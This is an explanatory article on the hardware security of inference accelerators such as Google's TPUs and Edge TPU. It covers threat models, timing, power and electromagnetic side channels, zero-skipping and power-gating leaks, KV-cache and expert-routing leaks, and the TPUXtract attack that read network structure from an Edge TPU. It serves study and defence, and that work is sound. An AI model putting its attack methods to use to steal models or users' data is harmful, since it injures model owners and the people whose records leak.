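# Security of Chips That Run Trained Neural Networks

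## What an inference accelerator is and what an attacker may want from it

An inference accelerator is a chip specialised for running trained neural networks. A neural network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The number, type, size and settings of the layers make up the model structure. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's answers are good enough. During inference, which comes after training, users send inputs and the network returns answers without changing the weights.

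Google began using its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) for inference in data centres in 2015. It added a version for training in 2017 and a small, low-power version, the Edge TPU, in 2018 (Seshadri, Akin and colleagues, *An Evaluation of Edge TPU Accelerators for Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2021). The security of such chips concerns what an attacker can steal, corrupt or block through the hardware, for instance by reading a memory chip or measuring power use. Many of these attacks work even when the software has no bugs.

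### The path of a request

A request to a classifier that labels skin photographs as benign or malignant starts on the host, the ordinary computer the accelerator is attached to. The host turns the photograph into numbers and sends them to the accelerator, often over PCIe, the standard fast connection between a computer and its add-on cards. In a data-centre TPU, according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, the host streams the data into a queue, and the TPU then moves them into its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is DRAM stacked in the same package as the processor. In the Edge TPU set-up that *Improving inference time in multi-TPU systems with profiled model segmentation* (2025) describes, the host also supplies the instructions, which a compiler has prepared in advance.

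The chip also needs the model's weights, which usually do not fit in its on-chip memory (SRAM). SRAM is fast but takes up a lot of silicon. Google's current inference chip, the TPU 8i, has 384 MB of SRAM and 288 GB of HBM, 750 times as much, according to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). The connection between the two carries up to 8,601 GB per second, enough to read the entire HBM about thirty times a second. Google's Edge TPU has only about 8 MB of SRAM. According to Coral's product documentation, *Edge TPU Compiler*, space is set aside for the program first, weights are stored in what remains, and the chip fetches the rest of the weights from external memory.

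*Mitigating Edge Machine Learning Inference Bottlenecks* (2021) reports on 24 of Google's models for small devices, with a commercial Edge TPU as the baseline. On average, fetching weights from off-chip memory used 50.3% of the energy, and moving them around on the chip used another 30.9%. For an attacker, this means the most valuable data in the system spend much of their time in transit, some of it over wires outside the chip.

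Once weights and inputs are in the on-chip buffers, the arithmetic starts. The basic part is the multiply-accumulate unit, which multiplies one weight by one activation and adds the product to a running total. For a small layer with four inputs, the first output is

y₁ = w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + w₁₃x₃ + w₁₄x₄

and the other outputs follow the same pattern with weights of their own. Seshadri and colleagues work through a case with four such outputs on an Edge TPU. In the first step the chip multiplies x₁ by the first weight of all four outputs at once and stores four partial sums. In the second step it does the same with x₂ and adds the products to those sums. After four steps it has done sixteen multiplications and all four outputs are ready.

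A data-centre TPU does this on a much larger grid, called a systolic array, in which each unit passes its result directly to its neighbour, so the chip doesn't have to go back to memory mid-multiplication. The grid is 128 by 128 units in older generations and 256 by 256 in the TPU v6e and TPU7x. Most layers are larger than the grid, so the compiler cuts the matrices into tiles that fit it, as Google Cloud's *Introduction to Cloud TPU* explains. The chip copies in new chunks while computing on earlier ones, which *How to Think About TPUs* calls pipelining.

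The activations then go back into on-chip memory, or out to DRAM if there is no room, and the next layer reads them from there. After the last layer the TPU puts the result into an outgoing queue. The host collects it and sends the label to the user.

An accelerator that runs a language model also stores a KV cache. The model produces its answer piece by piece, and the cache keeps intermediate values from the text so far to avoid recomputing them for each piece. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) lists this cache among the secrets of a language-model accelerator because it contains users' prompts and their context.

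### Edge chips, data-centre chips, FPGAs and GPUs

Who can attack a chip depends largely on where it is. An edge chip is inside a phone, a camera or a medical device, and its owner may be the attacker. Anyone can buy such a device, open it and measure it for as long as they like. A data-centre chip is in a guarded building, where the likelier attackers are an employee or another customer who shares the machine. This distinction is becoming less clear. In *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026), Amin Vahdat, who heads AI infrastructure at Google, writes that TPUs have nearly 100 customers and that some now install them in their own data centres.

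A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange after manufacture by loading a new configuration. Researchers like FPGAs because they can build an accelerator of their own design on one and attack it. These experiments show how attacks work in principle, but a design the researchers know fully is an easier target than a sealed commercial product. Cloud FPGAs carry a separate risk because, if several customers share one, an attacker can place circuits on the same chip as the victim's.

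Graphics processing units (GPUs) run most of the same networks, and much of the evidence on accelerator security comes from them, but they are general-purpose processors, not inference accelerators in the strict sense. According to Google Cloud, a GPU has some 2,500 to 5,000 arithmetic units, which must access registers or shared memory for every calculation. StorageReview says that a GPU distributes work among thousands of small cores while the program runs, whereas a TPU has a few very large matrix units, a scratchpad memory controlled by software, and a compiler that plans the work beforehand.

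Some GPU attacks depend on features that differ between GPUs and other accelerators. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) surveys side channels, which are physical or timing effects of a computation that reveal something about its data. It lists cache probing and the monitoring of context switches (when a processor changes from one program to another) among the techniques available to someone sharing a cloud machine. Cache probing works because a GPU's cache keeps or discards data according to what programs have recently used. Coral notes that the Edge TPU's "cache" does not work this way, so the attack would have to exploit something else there. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) includes in its review of GPU weaknesses flaws in Multi-Instance GPU, NVIDIA's method of dividing one GPU among several users. These flaws may not apply to other accelerators either.

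Attacks on the connection to the host should transfer better. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the Hermes attack, in which researchers with physical access to a GPU machine extracted entire models from unencrypted PCIe traffic. TPUs also use PCIe, although an attacker would have to interpret different commands. How much carries over is mostly unknown because few people have looked. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, 2025) found that security research had concentrated on GPUs and paid little attention to TPUs or chips designed specifically for language models. It also warned that the same attack may affect different designs differently.

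### Who has to trust whom

Suppose a start-up (the model owner) has trained the skin classifier, a hospital (the user) uses it, and a cloud company (the operator) runs it. A chip maker, which has its own suppliers, made the chip. Other customers of the cloud company, called co-tenants, may have work on the same machine.

The model owner has to trust the operator not to copy the weights, and the chip not to leak them. The hospital has to trust the operator with its patients' photographs and to trust that the answer came from the model it paid for. Sometimes another party also relies on that answer. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) therefore adds a verifier, who receives the results and checks that they are trustworthy before anyone acts on them. In the hospital example, the verifier could be an insurer.

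Operators also face a risk because their customers run code that the operators did not write. Google Cloud, for example, gives TPU customers root access (full administrative control) on the virtual machine attached to the TPU. The operator and every co-tenant then depend on the hardware and underlying software to keep customers apart. They all depend on the chip maker, which depends on outside firms for parts of the design and often for manufacture.

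Chip makers have started to sell hardware that shortens this list. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that isolates a computation from the machine's owner and its other software. On 9 November 2026 Google announced the TPU 8tx, which has a TEE. Data are normally protected by encryption in storage and on the network, but a processor has to decrypt them to work on them, as Dotson (2026) explains in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*. The 8tx is meant to protect user data and weights during processing too. The host processor comes from AMD. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, AMD's technology checks the identity and security configuration of each TPU before letting it reach protected memory.

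Checks of this kind rely on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware identifying itself and the software it started. If the scheme works, a model owner can put weights on a machine in someone else's building without trusting the building's operators, but must still trust Google and AMD. The owner currently has little basis for that trust. TechRadar reports that key security details remain unpublished, and Google lists the product as "coming soon".

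### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers divide what can go wrong into three kinds of loss, and *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) applies this division to neural networks.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people learn the inputs, the outputs and the model. An attacker breaks confidentiality by working out from a chip's power use that the skin classifier has just returned "malignant" for a particular patient. This is a breach even if the attacker never sees the photograph, because the label is itself health information.

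Integrity means that the input, the weights and the computation are authentic, so the answer is the one the model would give. An attacker could violate integrity by altering a few bits of the stored weights so that a classifier calls melanomas benign, and a hospital using it may not notice for some time.

Availability means that the accelerator answers valid requests in time. If an attacker stalls the accelerator while a surgeon is waiting mid-operation for the classifier to judge the edge of a wound, availability is lost even though every secret is safe and every weight is correct. Lee and colleagues cite self-driving cars as a case where delay alone can cause harm.

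Of the things to keep secret, the weights attract the most concern. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, explained in a report on protecting weights that they are the end product of all the data, algorithms and computing power that go into training. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model structure and enough computing power for inference, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The structure is harder to keep secret than the weights because it is a small piece of information that many employees have to know, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights anyway.

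Those prices are from 2024, but the concern has since become a selling point. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page, as of November 2026, presents the TPU 8tx as a system for companies and governments that run "frontier or proprietary models" alongside their most sensitive data. This is a vendor's view of its market and doesn't measure what a stolen model is worth, but it indicates that model owners' and users' secrets now often sit on the same chip, and that customers will pay to protect both.

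If the developer has published the weights, an attacker has no need to steal them. RAND therefore sees no value in guarding individual copies of an open model. The hospital would still want to keep its photographs private and prevent anyone from altering its copy of the weights.

### What the attacker can reach

Lee and colleagues sort hardware attacks into three scenarios by how much of the system lies within the attacker's reach.

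In the mildest scenario, the attacker can access the parts around the accelerator but not the chip itself. The main target is off-chip memory. DRAM holds its contents for a short while after the power goes off, which can be long enough for someone to read them on another machine. An attacker can also probe the wires between memory and chip to read the data and the addresses the chip accesses. Attackers can corrupt data too. Lasers and electromagnetic pulses can flip stored bits, and so can Rowhammer, which works by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of DRAM and requires no physical access. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (2026) describes a defence designed for this scenario. It assumes that an attacker cannot observe or tamper with the inside of the accelerator, treats all external memory and wiring as untrusted, and excludes power and electromagnetic measurements.

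The boundary between "on the chip" and "off the chip" is less clear than it was. HBM sits inside the processor's package, where its connection is hard to probe, so some threat models for GPUs treat it as trusted. This attacker may therefore be unable to reach the weights in a TPU 8i's HBM, but can reach them on a small device with an ordinary memory chip beside the accelerator.

A stronger attacker can observe the accelerator itself through side channels such as power use, electromagnetic radiation and timing. They can also disturb it through fault injection, which means deliberately causing errors, for example by briefly upsetting the chip's clock or supply voltage. Most of these attacks require physical access, but Lee and colleagues point to experiments in which attackers worked remotely, through a software interface for monitoring power or from their own circuit on a shared FPGA. The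 most drastic methods involve opening the package and probing the wires inside. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* notes that a modern GPU's dense layered packaging makes this difficult and quite likely to destroy the chip. That risk is a better deterrent for an expensive data-centre processor than for a cheap edge chip, which an attacker can buy in quantity.

In the last scenario, unlike the previous two, someone has added a malicious circuit, called a hardware trojan, to the chip during design or manufacture. The trojan can leak data, falsify results or drain a battery, and ordinary factory tests will probably miss it if it reacts only to a rare event. *HAMLOCK* (2025) considers customers who send a trained model to a malicious outside manufacturer for a custom chip. The attack takes effect only when the model runs on the altered hardware, so inspecting the model alone reveals nothing wrong.

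A defence against one of these attackers may be useless against another. For example, encrypting off-chip memory does not stop an attacker who measures the radiation from the chip. The protection in *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* excludes physical attacks and denial of service, which is reasonable for a cheap device but leaves out many of the attacks its owner could try. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* allows for an attacker at every stage from design to daily use. Some part of the chip must still be trustworthy, and in that proposal it is a small block of reconfigurable logic that monitors the rest.

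The three scenarios also leave out the host. An attacker who controls the host may be able to read data before it reaches the accelerator, and can stop sending the accelerator work. Confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs is meant to keep data secret even from whoever runs the host, but it does not protect against this kind of denial of service.

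## How the threats differ from those to general-purpose processors

Most of what engineers know about hardware attacks comes from attacks on general-purpose processors (CPUs) and encryption circuits. Inference accelerators share many of the same weaknesses. For example, the current they draw depends on the data they process, and they use the same DRAM. But Lee and colleagues list five differences that they argue "often" make an attacker's work harder. This is a generalisation that can be tested against each attack on a real chip.

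### Five differences

Every input to a neural network passes through the same layers in the same order, so a compiler can plan an accelerator's work in advance. The program therefore needs no conditional branches, which are instructions that choose a processor's next step based on a value. The arithmetic can also take a fixed amount of time. On some microcontrollers (small, cheap processors), the running time of ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, depends on the number it receives. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers identified the type of activation function from its running time. An accelerator can have a dedicated ReLU circuit that always takes the same number of clock cycles. An attacker who measures time then learns only coarse facts, such as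 how long a whole layer took.

Accelerators also perform many operations at once. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google's first TPU had 65,536 multiply-accumulate units. Anyone measuring such a chip's power use or electromagnetic radiation records the combined effect of thousands of multiplications, each with its own weight and input, and may not know which unit is performing which multiplication at a given moment.

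The secret an attacker wants can also be much larger. A key for AES, the standard cipher, has 128 or 256 bits. A language model with seven billion 8-bit weights has 56 billion bits, more than 400 million times as many as the shorter key. Lee and colleagues observe that many attackers therefore target the model structure, or the class the network assigned to an input, rather than the full set of weights.

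A little random noise in a neural network's weights barely changes its accuracy, whereas one wrong bit in a cipher's key corrupts everything encrypted with it. Random faults are therefore a poor way to attack a network, and an attacker has to work out which bits would do the most damage. Some single-bit errors do matter, such as one in the top bit of a floating-point weight's exponent, which can change the weight enormously. Inference never updates the weights, so a corrupted one stays wrong until someone reloads it.

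Finally, neural networks have no standard design. The AES encryption algorithm is public, so an attacker can guess part of a key, calculate what the chip would do if the guess were right, and compare the prediction with a measurement. Networks differ in their structure, numerical precision and how many of their weights are zero. An attacker who doesn't know these details has to find them out before trying to recover the weights.

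Some of these obstacles are weaker than they seem. A copy of a network with small errors in its weights may work almost as well as the original, whereas a cryptographic key with 1% of its bits wrong is useless. The tolerance for errors that makes a network harder to sabotage therefore also makes it easier to steal. The lack of a standard algorithm offers little protection to a company that runs a published model or a lightly modified version of one. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* also disputes how regular deep-learning execution is, describing it as dynamic and irregular because input sizes vary, chips mix number formats and compilers rearrange the work. According to the paper, this irregularity adds noise that hinders attackers but also makes defences harder to design.

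### Why a fixed matrix unit keeps time

The clearest contrast with a CPU is in running time. Simple implementations of RSA, another well-known cipher, process a secret key bit by bit. The processor squares a number for each bit, and also does a multiplication if the bit is 1. If each operation takes 1,000 cycles, the 8-bit key 10000001 takes eight squarings and two multiplications, or 10,000 cycles, and 11111111 takes 16,000. Someone who measures the total time can work out how many ones the key contains, and someone who can time the individual steps can read the bits themselves. The usual remedy is constant-time programming, in which the processor executes the same instructions whatever the secret is.

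A systolic array, the grid of multiply-accumulate units in a TPU, behaves this way without any special programming. For an array that holds the weights in place while the inputs flow through, *ArrayFlex* (2022) gives the duration of one matrix multiplication as

cycles = 2R + C + T − 2

where R and C are the numbers of rows and columns in the grid and T is the number of input rows. Loading the weights takes R cycles. The first input needs another C − 1 cycles to reach the last column, the sums need R − 1 cycles to travel down a column, and the T input rows enter one per cycle.

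A layer with four inputs and four outputs fits a 4-by-4 grid and takes 8 + 4 + 1 − 2 = 11 cycles to process a single input row. On a 256-by-256 grid, a batch of 200 inputs takes 512 + 256 + 200 − 2 = 966 cycles, or about 1.4 microseconds at the 700 MHz of Google's first TPU. It would still take 966 cycles if every weight and every input were zero. *SystolicAttention* (2025) counts one more cycle for a square grid, and *Systolic Array Data Flows for Efficient Matrix Multiplication in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that SCALE-Sim, a simulator for such chips, uses the same formula as *ArrayFlex*. In practice, pipelining hides part of this time, but it also follows a fixed pattern.

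The formula contains only sizes, but these can be secret. With 100 inputs instead of 200, the same multiplication takes 866 cycles. Someone who knows the grid can work backwards from a layer's duration to its likely dimensions. Even on a perfectly regular chip, timing can therefore reveal the model's structure, though not its weights or inputs.

Google chose this regularity for response time rather than security. Jouppi and colleagues explain that users were waiting for answers, so the response time of the slowest 1% of requests mattered most. A chip with predictable timing could guarantee it better. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) use the same property for security in *GuardNN*, which proposes an accelerator that encrypts everything outside the chip. They consider it safe from timing attacks because neither its running time nor its memory accesses depend on inputs or weights. This holds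 only if the accelerator works "without dynamic pruning", a technique that skips parts of the network that seem unimportant for a particular input. The regular memory accesses also reduce the overhead of memory protection.

### Guesses and caches

CPUs also leak information through two features that simple accelerators lack. The first is speculative execution. When a CPU reaches a branch whose outcome is not yet determined, it predicts the outcome and keeps executing. If the prediction is wrong, the CPU discards the results, but the discarded work still leaves traces. In the Spectre attacks, made public in 2018, an attacker causes a wrong prediction that makes a program briefly use data it should not access, then recovers the data from the traces.

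The traces are usually in a cache, a small fast memory that several programs may share. An attacker can fill it with data, let the victim run, and then time how long the data take to read back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the victim used. This also works against neural networks that run on a CPU. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* cites Cache Telepathy, which recovered the structure of image-recognition networks by monitoring which parts of a shared mathematics library the victim used.

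The first TPU had no branches to predict, and software decided what went into its on-chip memory. Control circuits took up only 2% of the chip. Attacks that exploit branch prediction or hardware-managed caches therefore don't work on the accelerator itself, though they may still work on the host beside it.

The Apple Neural Engine, the accelerator in nearly every iPhone in use today, is similarly rigid. Apple documents very little about it, so Bryngelson (2026) reverse-engineered it in *Apple Neural Engine*. The compiler turns a network into a fixed sequence of operations that cannot change in response to the values computed.

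### Where the work depends on the data

Regular execution, which does the same work for every input, is wasteful because many activations are zero, many inputs are easy, and most questions need only part of a large model. Designers save time and energy by skipping the unnecessary work, but which work can be skipped depends on the data.

The simplest case is zero-skipping, in which a chip leaves out multiplications by zero because they add nothing to a sum. Jouppi and colleagues omitted this kind of support from the first TPU only because they were short of time, and gave it high priority for later designs. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) reports what appears to be zero-skipping in Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a matrix unit in Intel's server CPUs since the fourth generation of Xeon Scalable processors. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took 54,005 cycles on average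 when none of the numbers were zero, 45,953 when half were, and 38,747 when all were.

They used this difference to find out which weights of a hidden network were zero. A zero input shortens the running time only if the matching weight is not zero. They sent many inputs through the network's ordinary interface and timed the answers. Their success rate was 60% after five minutes, and after 50 minutes they had classified all 64 weights correctly. The attack needed no special privileges, and Intel confirmed the finding. However, the network had only one layer, and the attack does not reveal the values of the non-zero weights, so it falls far short of stealing a commercial model.

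Asher, Dizani and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureBleed*, used the same effect to infer information from private records that a service looks up before answering. For example, an insurer might send a patient's identifier to a hospital's model, which fetches the patient's history and returns only a label. The history changes how many activations are zero, and therefore how long the answer takes. In Texas hospital records, they identified which of ten kinds of surgery a patient had undergone with 61% accuracy on AMX and 70% on NVIDIA's A100 GPU, where random guessing would give 10%. Accuracy on the GPU ranged from 99% for Caesarean sections to 24% for operations on blood vessels.

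These figures overstate what timing alone reveals, because the attackers' classifier also used the returned label and non-sensitive facts about the patient. For a patient's sex, it reached 66% on the GPU, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The timing gaps are also harder to measure over a network. They were typically 20,000 to 30,000 cycles, and a related study of AMX measured random variation of about 30,000 cycles on a busy network only one hop from the server, so a remote attacker would probably have to repeat each query many times.

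Intel and NVIDIA confirmed the results but said they could not guarantee privacy against such attacks, since the optimisation that the attacks exploit also provides the speed advantage. They recommended software defences. Asher and colleagues propose delaying every answer until the slowest possible one would be ready. This made the service 7.24% slower on average, whereas switching off zero-skipping would double the running time.

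Other shortcuts are part of the model, so they would affect even a chip with perfectly regular arithmetic. A network with early exits stops after a few layers if its confidence score is already high. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, has 64 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses six per token.

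The choice of experts can reveal what a prompt is about. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) fed DeepSeek-V2 Lite synthetic health records and counted how many tokens went to each expert. Of the model's 1,664 experts, 353 showed a clear difference in load between prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia, and 85 showed one between prompts about liver cancer and prompts about colon cancer. The researchers then recovered such patterns through side channels on an AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU, and report success rates of 99.8% for inferring patients' private inputs and 92.8% for reconstructing the model's responses.

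Ding and colleagues gave their attacker considerable access. On the CPU, the attacker has to run on the same core as the victim and share its software library. On the GPU, the attacker needs access to performance counters, which a careful operator can withhold. The attacker also has to train on the same model beforehand. The underlying dependence would carry over to other accelerators, because the router chooses the same experts whichever chip the model runs on.

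With language models, the total running time also depends on the length of the text. A longer answer takes more steps, even if every step takes the same time. Some services speed this up with speculative decoding (unrelated to speculative execution), in which a method that uses little computation drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. The number of tokens the large model accepts depends on the text. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) cites an experiment in which the sizes of network packets and the boundaries between steps were enough to identify users' queries with over 90% accuracy. Encryption alone does not hide the size of a packet.

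### A matrix unit that falls asleep

A chip can also leak information through the way it saves power. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari et al., 2025) measured how long a single AMX multiplication took after different periods of idleness. It took about 50 cycles if the unit had just been in use, and after longer and longer pauses the time rose in steps to 600, 6,000, 9,000 and 20,000 cycles. The delay comes from power gating, in which the CPU switches off idle parts of the unit and needs time to wake them. The steps stayed the same whatever numbers the unit was multiplying, so this leak is different from zero-skipping. It reveals whether someone has used the unit recently.

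An attacker with a program on the same core can tell whether the victim has just used the unit by timing one multiplication of their own, which is fast if the victim has and slow if it has not. This is useful to the attacker if the victim's use of the unit depends on a secret. The attacker does not need to see the victim's output or time its answers.

Kalyanapu and colleagues tried this on a small network for recognising handwritten digits that could stop early. They made the short and long routes take the same total time, so that timing alone could not distinguish them, and still identified the route correctly in 99.72% of cases. They then used early exits to find out whether a particular text had been in a model's training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on, and so exit sooner. The attack recognised 78% of the training examples and misclassified 16%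 of the others as training examples, for an overall accuracy of 81%. A rights holder might use this method to look for evidence that a model was trained on their work, and someone else might use it to learn whose medical records a hospital had used.

The attack's perfect score on expert routing depended on favourable conditions. The test model had two experts of different depths, one with 24 layers and the other with as few as ten. The attack made no mistakes when the depths differed by at least eight layers, but its accuracy fell to 82% at a difference of four layers and to 46%, no better than guessing, at two. It would presumably fail against a model whose experts are all the same size.

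AMX also shows how a CPU's older security problems can combine with the hardware of an accelerator built into it. The 20,000-cycle delay is so large that Kalyanapu and colleagues could use it to send the results of a Spectre attack across a busy network, at about one bit every 15 seconds. A similar channel through an older Intel vector unit, with a difference of only about 150 cycles, disappeared in the noise. The AMX delays were visible even inside SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment.

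The defences increase power consumption or slow programs down. Keeping the unit awake all the time raised power consumption by up to 12%, and keeping it in its deepest sleep made programs 35% slower. Resetting it whenever the CPU switches between programs slowed them by less than 2% at fewer than ten switches a second, but by 30% at a thousand. Constant-time programming, the standard remedy in cryptography, could cause the largest slowdown, because a model that normally runs two of its 16 experts would have to run all of them, which could take eight times as long. Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that mitigates the most serious variants.

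How far this applies to dedicated chips is uncertain. Kalyanapu and colleagues expect similar leaks wherever a chip manages the power of its matrix units, including in phones' neural processors and GPUs, but they tested only AMX. None of *THOR*, *GATEBLEED* and *FeatureBleed* involved a TPU. Intel has confirmed all three, but they come from overlapping teams, so most of this evidence is the work of one group of researchers.

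### Sharing a chip with strangers

A systolic array's timing is regular only if nobody else is using it. To keep expensive chips busy, cloud operators can have customers take turns with the whole chip or let several use it at once. *SESAME* (Banerjee, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2020) identifies what each arrangement exposes.

When customers take turns using a chip, the main danger inside it is leftover data. A program that reads the on-chip memory without first loading anything may find the previous customer's activations there, so the chip has to wipe them. When customers share the chip at the same time, they also compete for its instruction queues, arithmetic units and connection to memory, and each can notice when another is slowing it down. Encryption does not solve this, since Banerjee and colleagues showed that a classifier could find the boundaries between a network's layers from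 the volume of memory traffic alone, without its contents or addresses.

One defence gives each customer private queues and makes memory traffic follow a pattern unrelated to the secret. It slowed inference on an FPGA prototype by 4% to 35%, depending on what the customers wanted to keep secret and whether they shared the chip. This is a large slowdown to restore a property that an unshared accelerator has without the defence.

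GPUs show how hard it is to isolate customers who share a chip. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU divides a GPU into partitions with separate computing units, but the partitions still share some parts. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) examined the GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module. The GPU counts how often it reads each region of the CPU's memory, and after 256 reads the driver moves the data into the GPU's own memory. The partitions share both the counters and the driver. By timing how long their own data took to move, an attacker in one partition could identify the language model running in another with around 90% accuracy, and estimate how many tokens it was processing with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

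NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue. It replied that the leak is coarse and that untrusted customers do not share NVLink, its fast connection between processors. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that the attack does not need a shared connection. NVIDIA is right that nobody read a prompt this way, but a customer who pays for isolation might reasonably expect their choice of model to stay hidden from other customers.

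Running workloads on separate chips may not be enough to isolate them. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a leak between two GPUs that had no direct link and shared only the host's memory system. The proposed defence is to place customers on different memory controllers. On Apple's chips the CPU and GPU share a cache, and *SLAC* (2026) reports that an ordinary program on the CPU could use that cache to recover the inputs and outputs of a language model on the GPU. Within a single GPU, *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) describes how timing differences in the unit that reads and writes memory revealed a complete 128-bit AES key.

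Software can create a shared cache even where the hardware has none. When two users' prompts begin with the same text, a language-model service can reuse the first prompt's KV cache for the second and answer it sooner. An attacker can therefore guess how another user's prompt begins, send that text, and see whether the reply is unusually quick. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) reports tests in which a single attempt under ordinary traffic was right 69.5% of the time, and a majority vote over nine attempts was right 89.5% of the time. Under heavier load, nine attempts reached only 56.2%, but an attacker can wait for traffic to fall. The dependable remedy is to keep separate caches for users who don't trust each other.

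## Reading a model's structure from a Google Edge TPU

Even on an accelerator with regular timing, a layer's duration depends on its size. Someone who sends a picture and waits for the label can measure only the total time. The owner of the device can open it and hold a small antenna over the chip to pick up radiation that changes from one layer to the next. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) used this radiation to read almost the whole structure of 18 image-processing networks from a Google Edge TPU. They did not recover the weights, although some press reports suggested they had.

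### Why a working chip radiates

A chip represents each bit as a voltage, high for 1 and low for 0. Changing a bit moves a little electric charge onto or off a wire, whereas leaving it the same takes almost no current, so the current rises and falls with the number of bits that change. As Horváth, Lauret and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2024), moving charges produce changing magnetic fields, which an antenna near the chip can record. Power use and radiation thus carry much the same information. However, an attacker can place the antenna over the part of the chip that does the arithmetic, while the supply current may also reflect activity in other parts.

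A common estimate of the signal is the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ between a register's old and new values. Changing a register from 0111 to 1000 flips four bits, while changing it from 0111 to 0110 flips only one, although both change the number by one. Attempts to recover weights rely on such tiny differences and need many recordings. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues conclude in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) that recovering a full set of exact weights under realistic conditions is still an open problem.

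The structure is much easier to see because it affects the overall shape of a single recording, called a trace. A convolution, the main type of layer in image recognition, moves a small grid of weights (a kernel) across the image and does the same multiplications at every position, so its trace repeats at regular intervals. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* describes traces from an FPGA accelerator in which ReLU appeared as sharp spikes and softmax, a function that turns final scores into probabilities, appeared as smooth curves. The trace also depends on how much computation a layer requires. For example, moving the kernel two pixels at a time instead of one requires less computation because the kernel is applied at only about a quarter as many positions.

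A layer's trace also depends on the layers before it, which makes reading a whole network difficult. Kurian and colleagues compare two small networks that take a 28-by-28 image. Each has a convolution followed by a pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. The convolution has 8 filters in the first network and 32 in the second. Each filter produces 27 × 27 = 729 numbers, so the pooling layer receives 5,832 numbers in the first network and 23,328 in the second. The pooling layer has the same settings in both networks, but its traces look very different.

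### What the attacker needs

The target was a Coral Dev Board, a small computer that Google sells with an Edge TPU on it. Google doesn't publish the chip's internal design, its instruction set or how its compiler works, but the attack requires none of this information. The attacker also doesn't need to know the victim's training data or see the network's outputs.

The attack still requires considerable access. The attacker must have the device in hand while it runs the victim's model, send it inputs of the right dimensions, and know which software it uses (here, TensorFlow Lite). They must also be able to run their own models on the same hardware. Kurian and colleagues did this on the board they were attacking, but a second device with the same specifications would do, according to NC State's December 2024 press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*. This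 condition is easy to meet for Coral boards, which anyone can buy, but it would be harder to meet for a chip that its maker installs only in its own products.

The equipment came from a professional laboratory and included a sensitive probe on a motorised table, a fast oscilloscope, and a device that starts the recording when it recognises a pattern in the signal. The researchers removed the board's fan and heat sink to bring the probe closer, then scanned the chip in a 10-by-10 grid to find where it radiated most. The strongest relevant signal was at 500 MHz, which they took to be the chip's undisclosed clock frequency. That frequency fits Google's advertised speed. If the chip has a 64-by-64 grid of multiply-accumulate units, as earlier research assumed, and each does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, the chip would perform 4,096 × 2 × 500 million, or about 4 trillion, operations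 per second.

### One layer at a time

The attack compares the victim's trace with templates, which are traces of layers whose settings the attacker already knows. For a convolution, Kurian and colleagues list nine possible numbers of filters, six kernel sizes, two activation functions, two step sizes and two ways of treating the image's edges, which gives 432 combinations. Pooling layers and depthwise convolutions (a type that filters each channel separately and needs less computation) have 48 combinations each. Fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, have 5,000. The first layer therefore has 5,528 candidates.

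The attacker runs each candidate on the Edge TPU, records its trace as a template, and slides the template along the victim's trace. At each position, the attacker measures similarity with Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two signals rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they have no linear relation. If a stretch of the victim's trace is 2, 5, 2, 5, a template of 1, 4, 1, 4 has a correlation of 1 with it, even though the template's signal is weaker throughout, and a template of 4, 4, 1, 1 has a correlation of 0. The template with the highest correlation reveals the layer's settings, and the position of that match reveals where the layer begins.

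In MobileNet V1, a compact network for phones, the best match for the first layer was a convolution with eight filters and a 3-by-3 kernel that moved two pixels at a time. The researchers then built two-layer networks that all started with that convolution but had different second layers. The best match for the second layer was a depthwise convolution. They continued adding layers this way until they had accounted for all the activity in the victim's trace.

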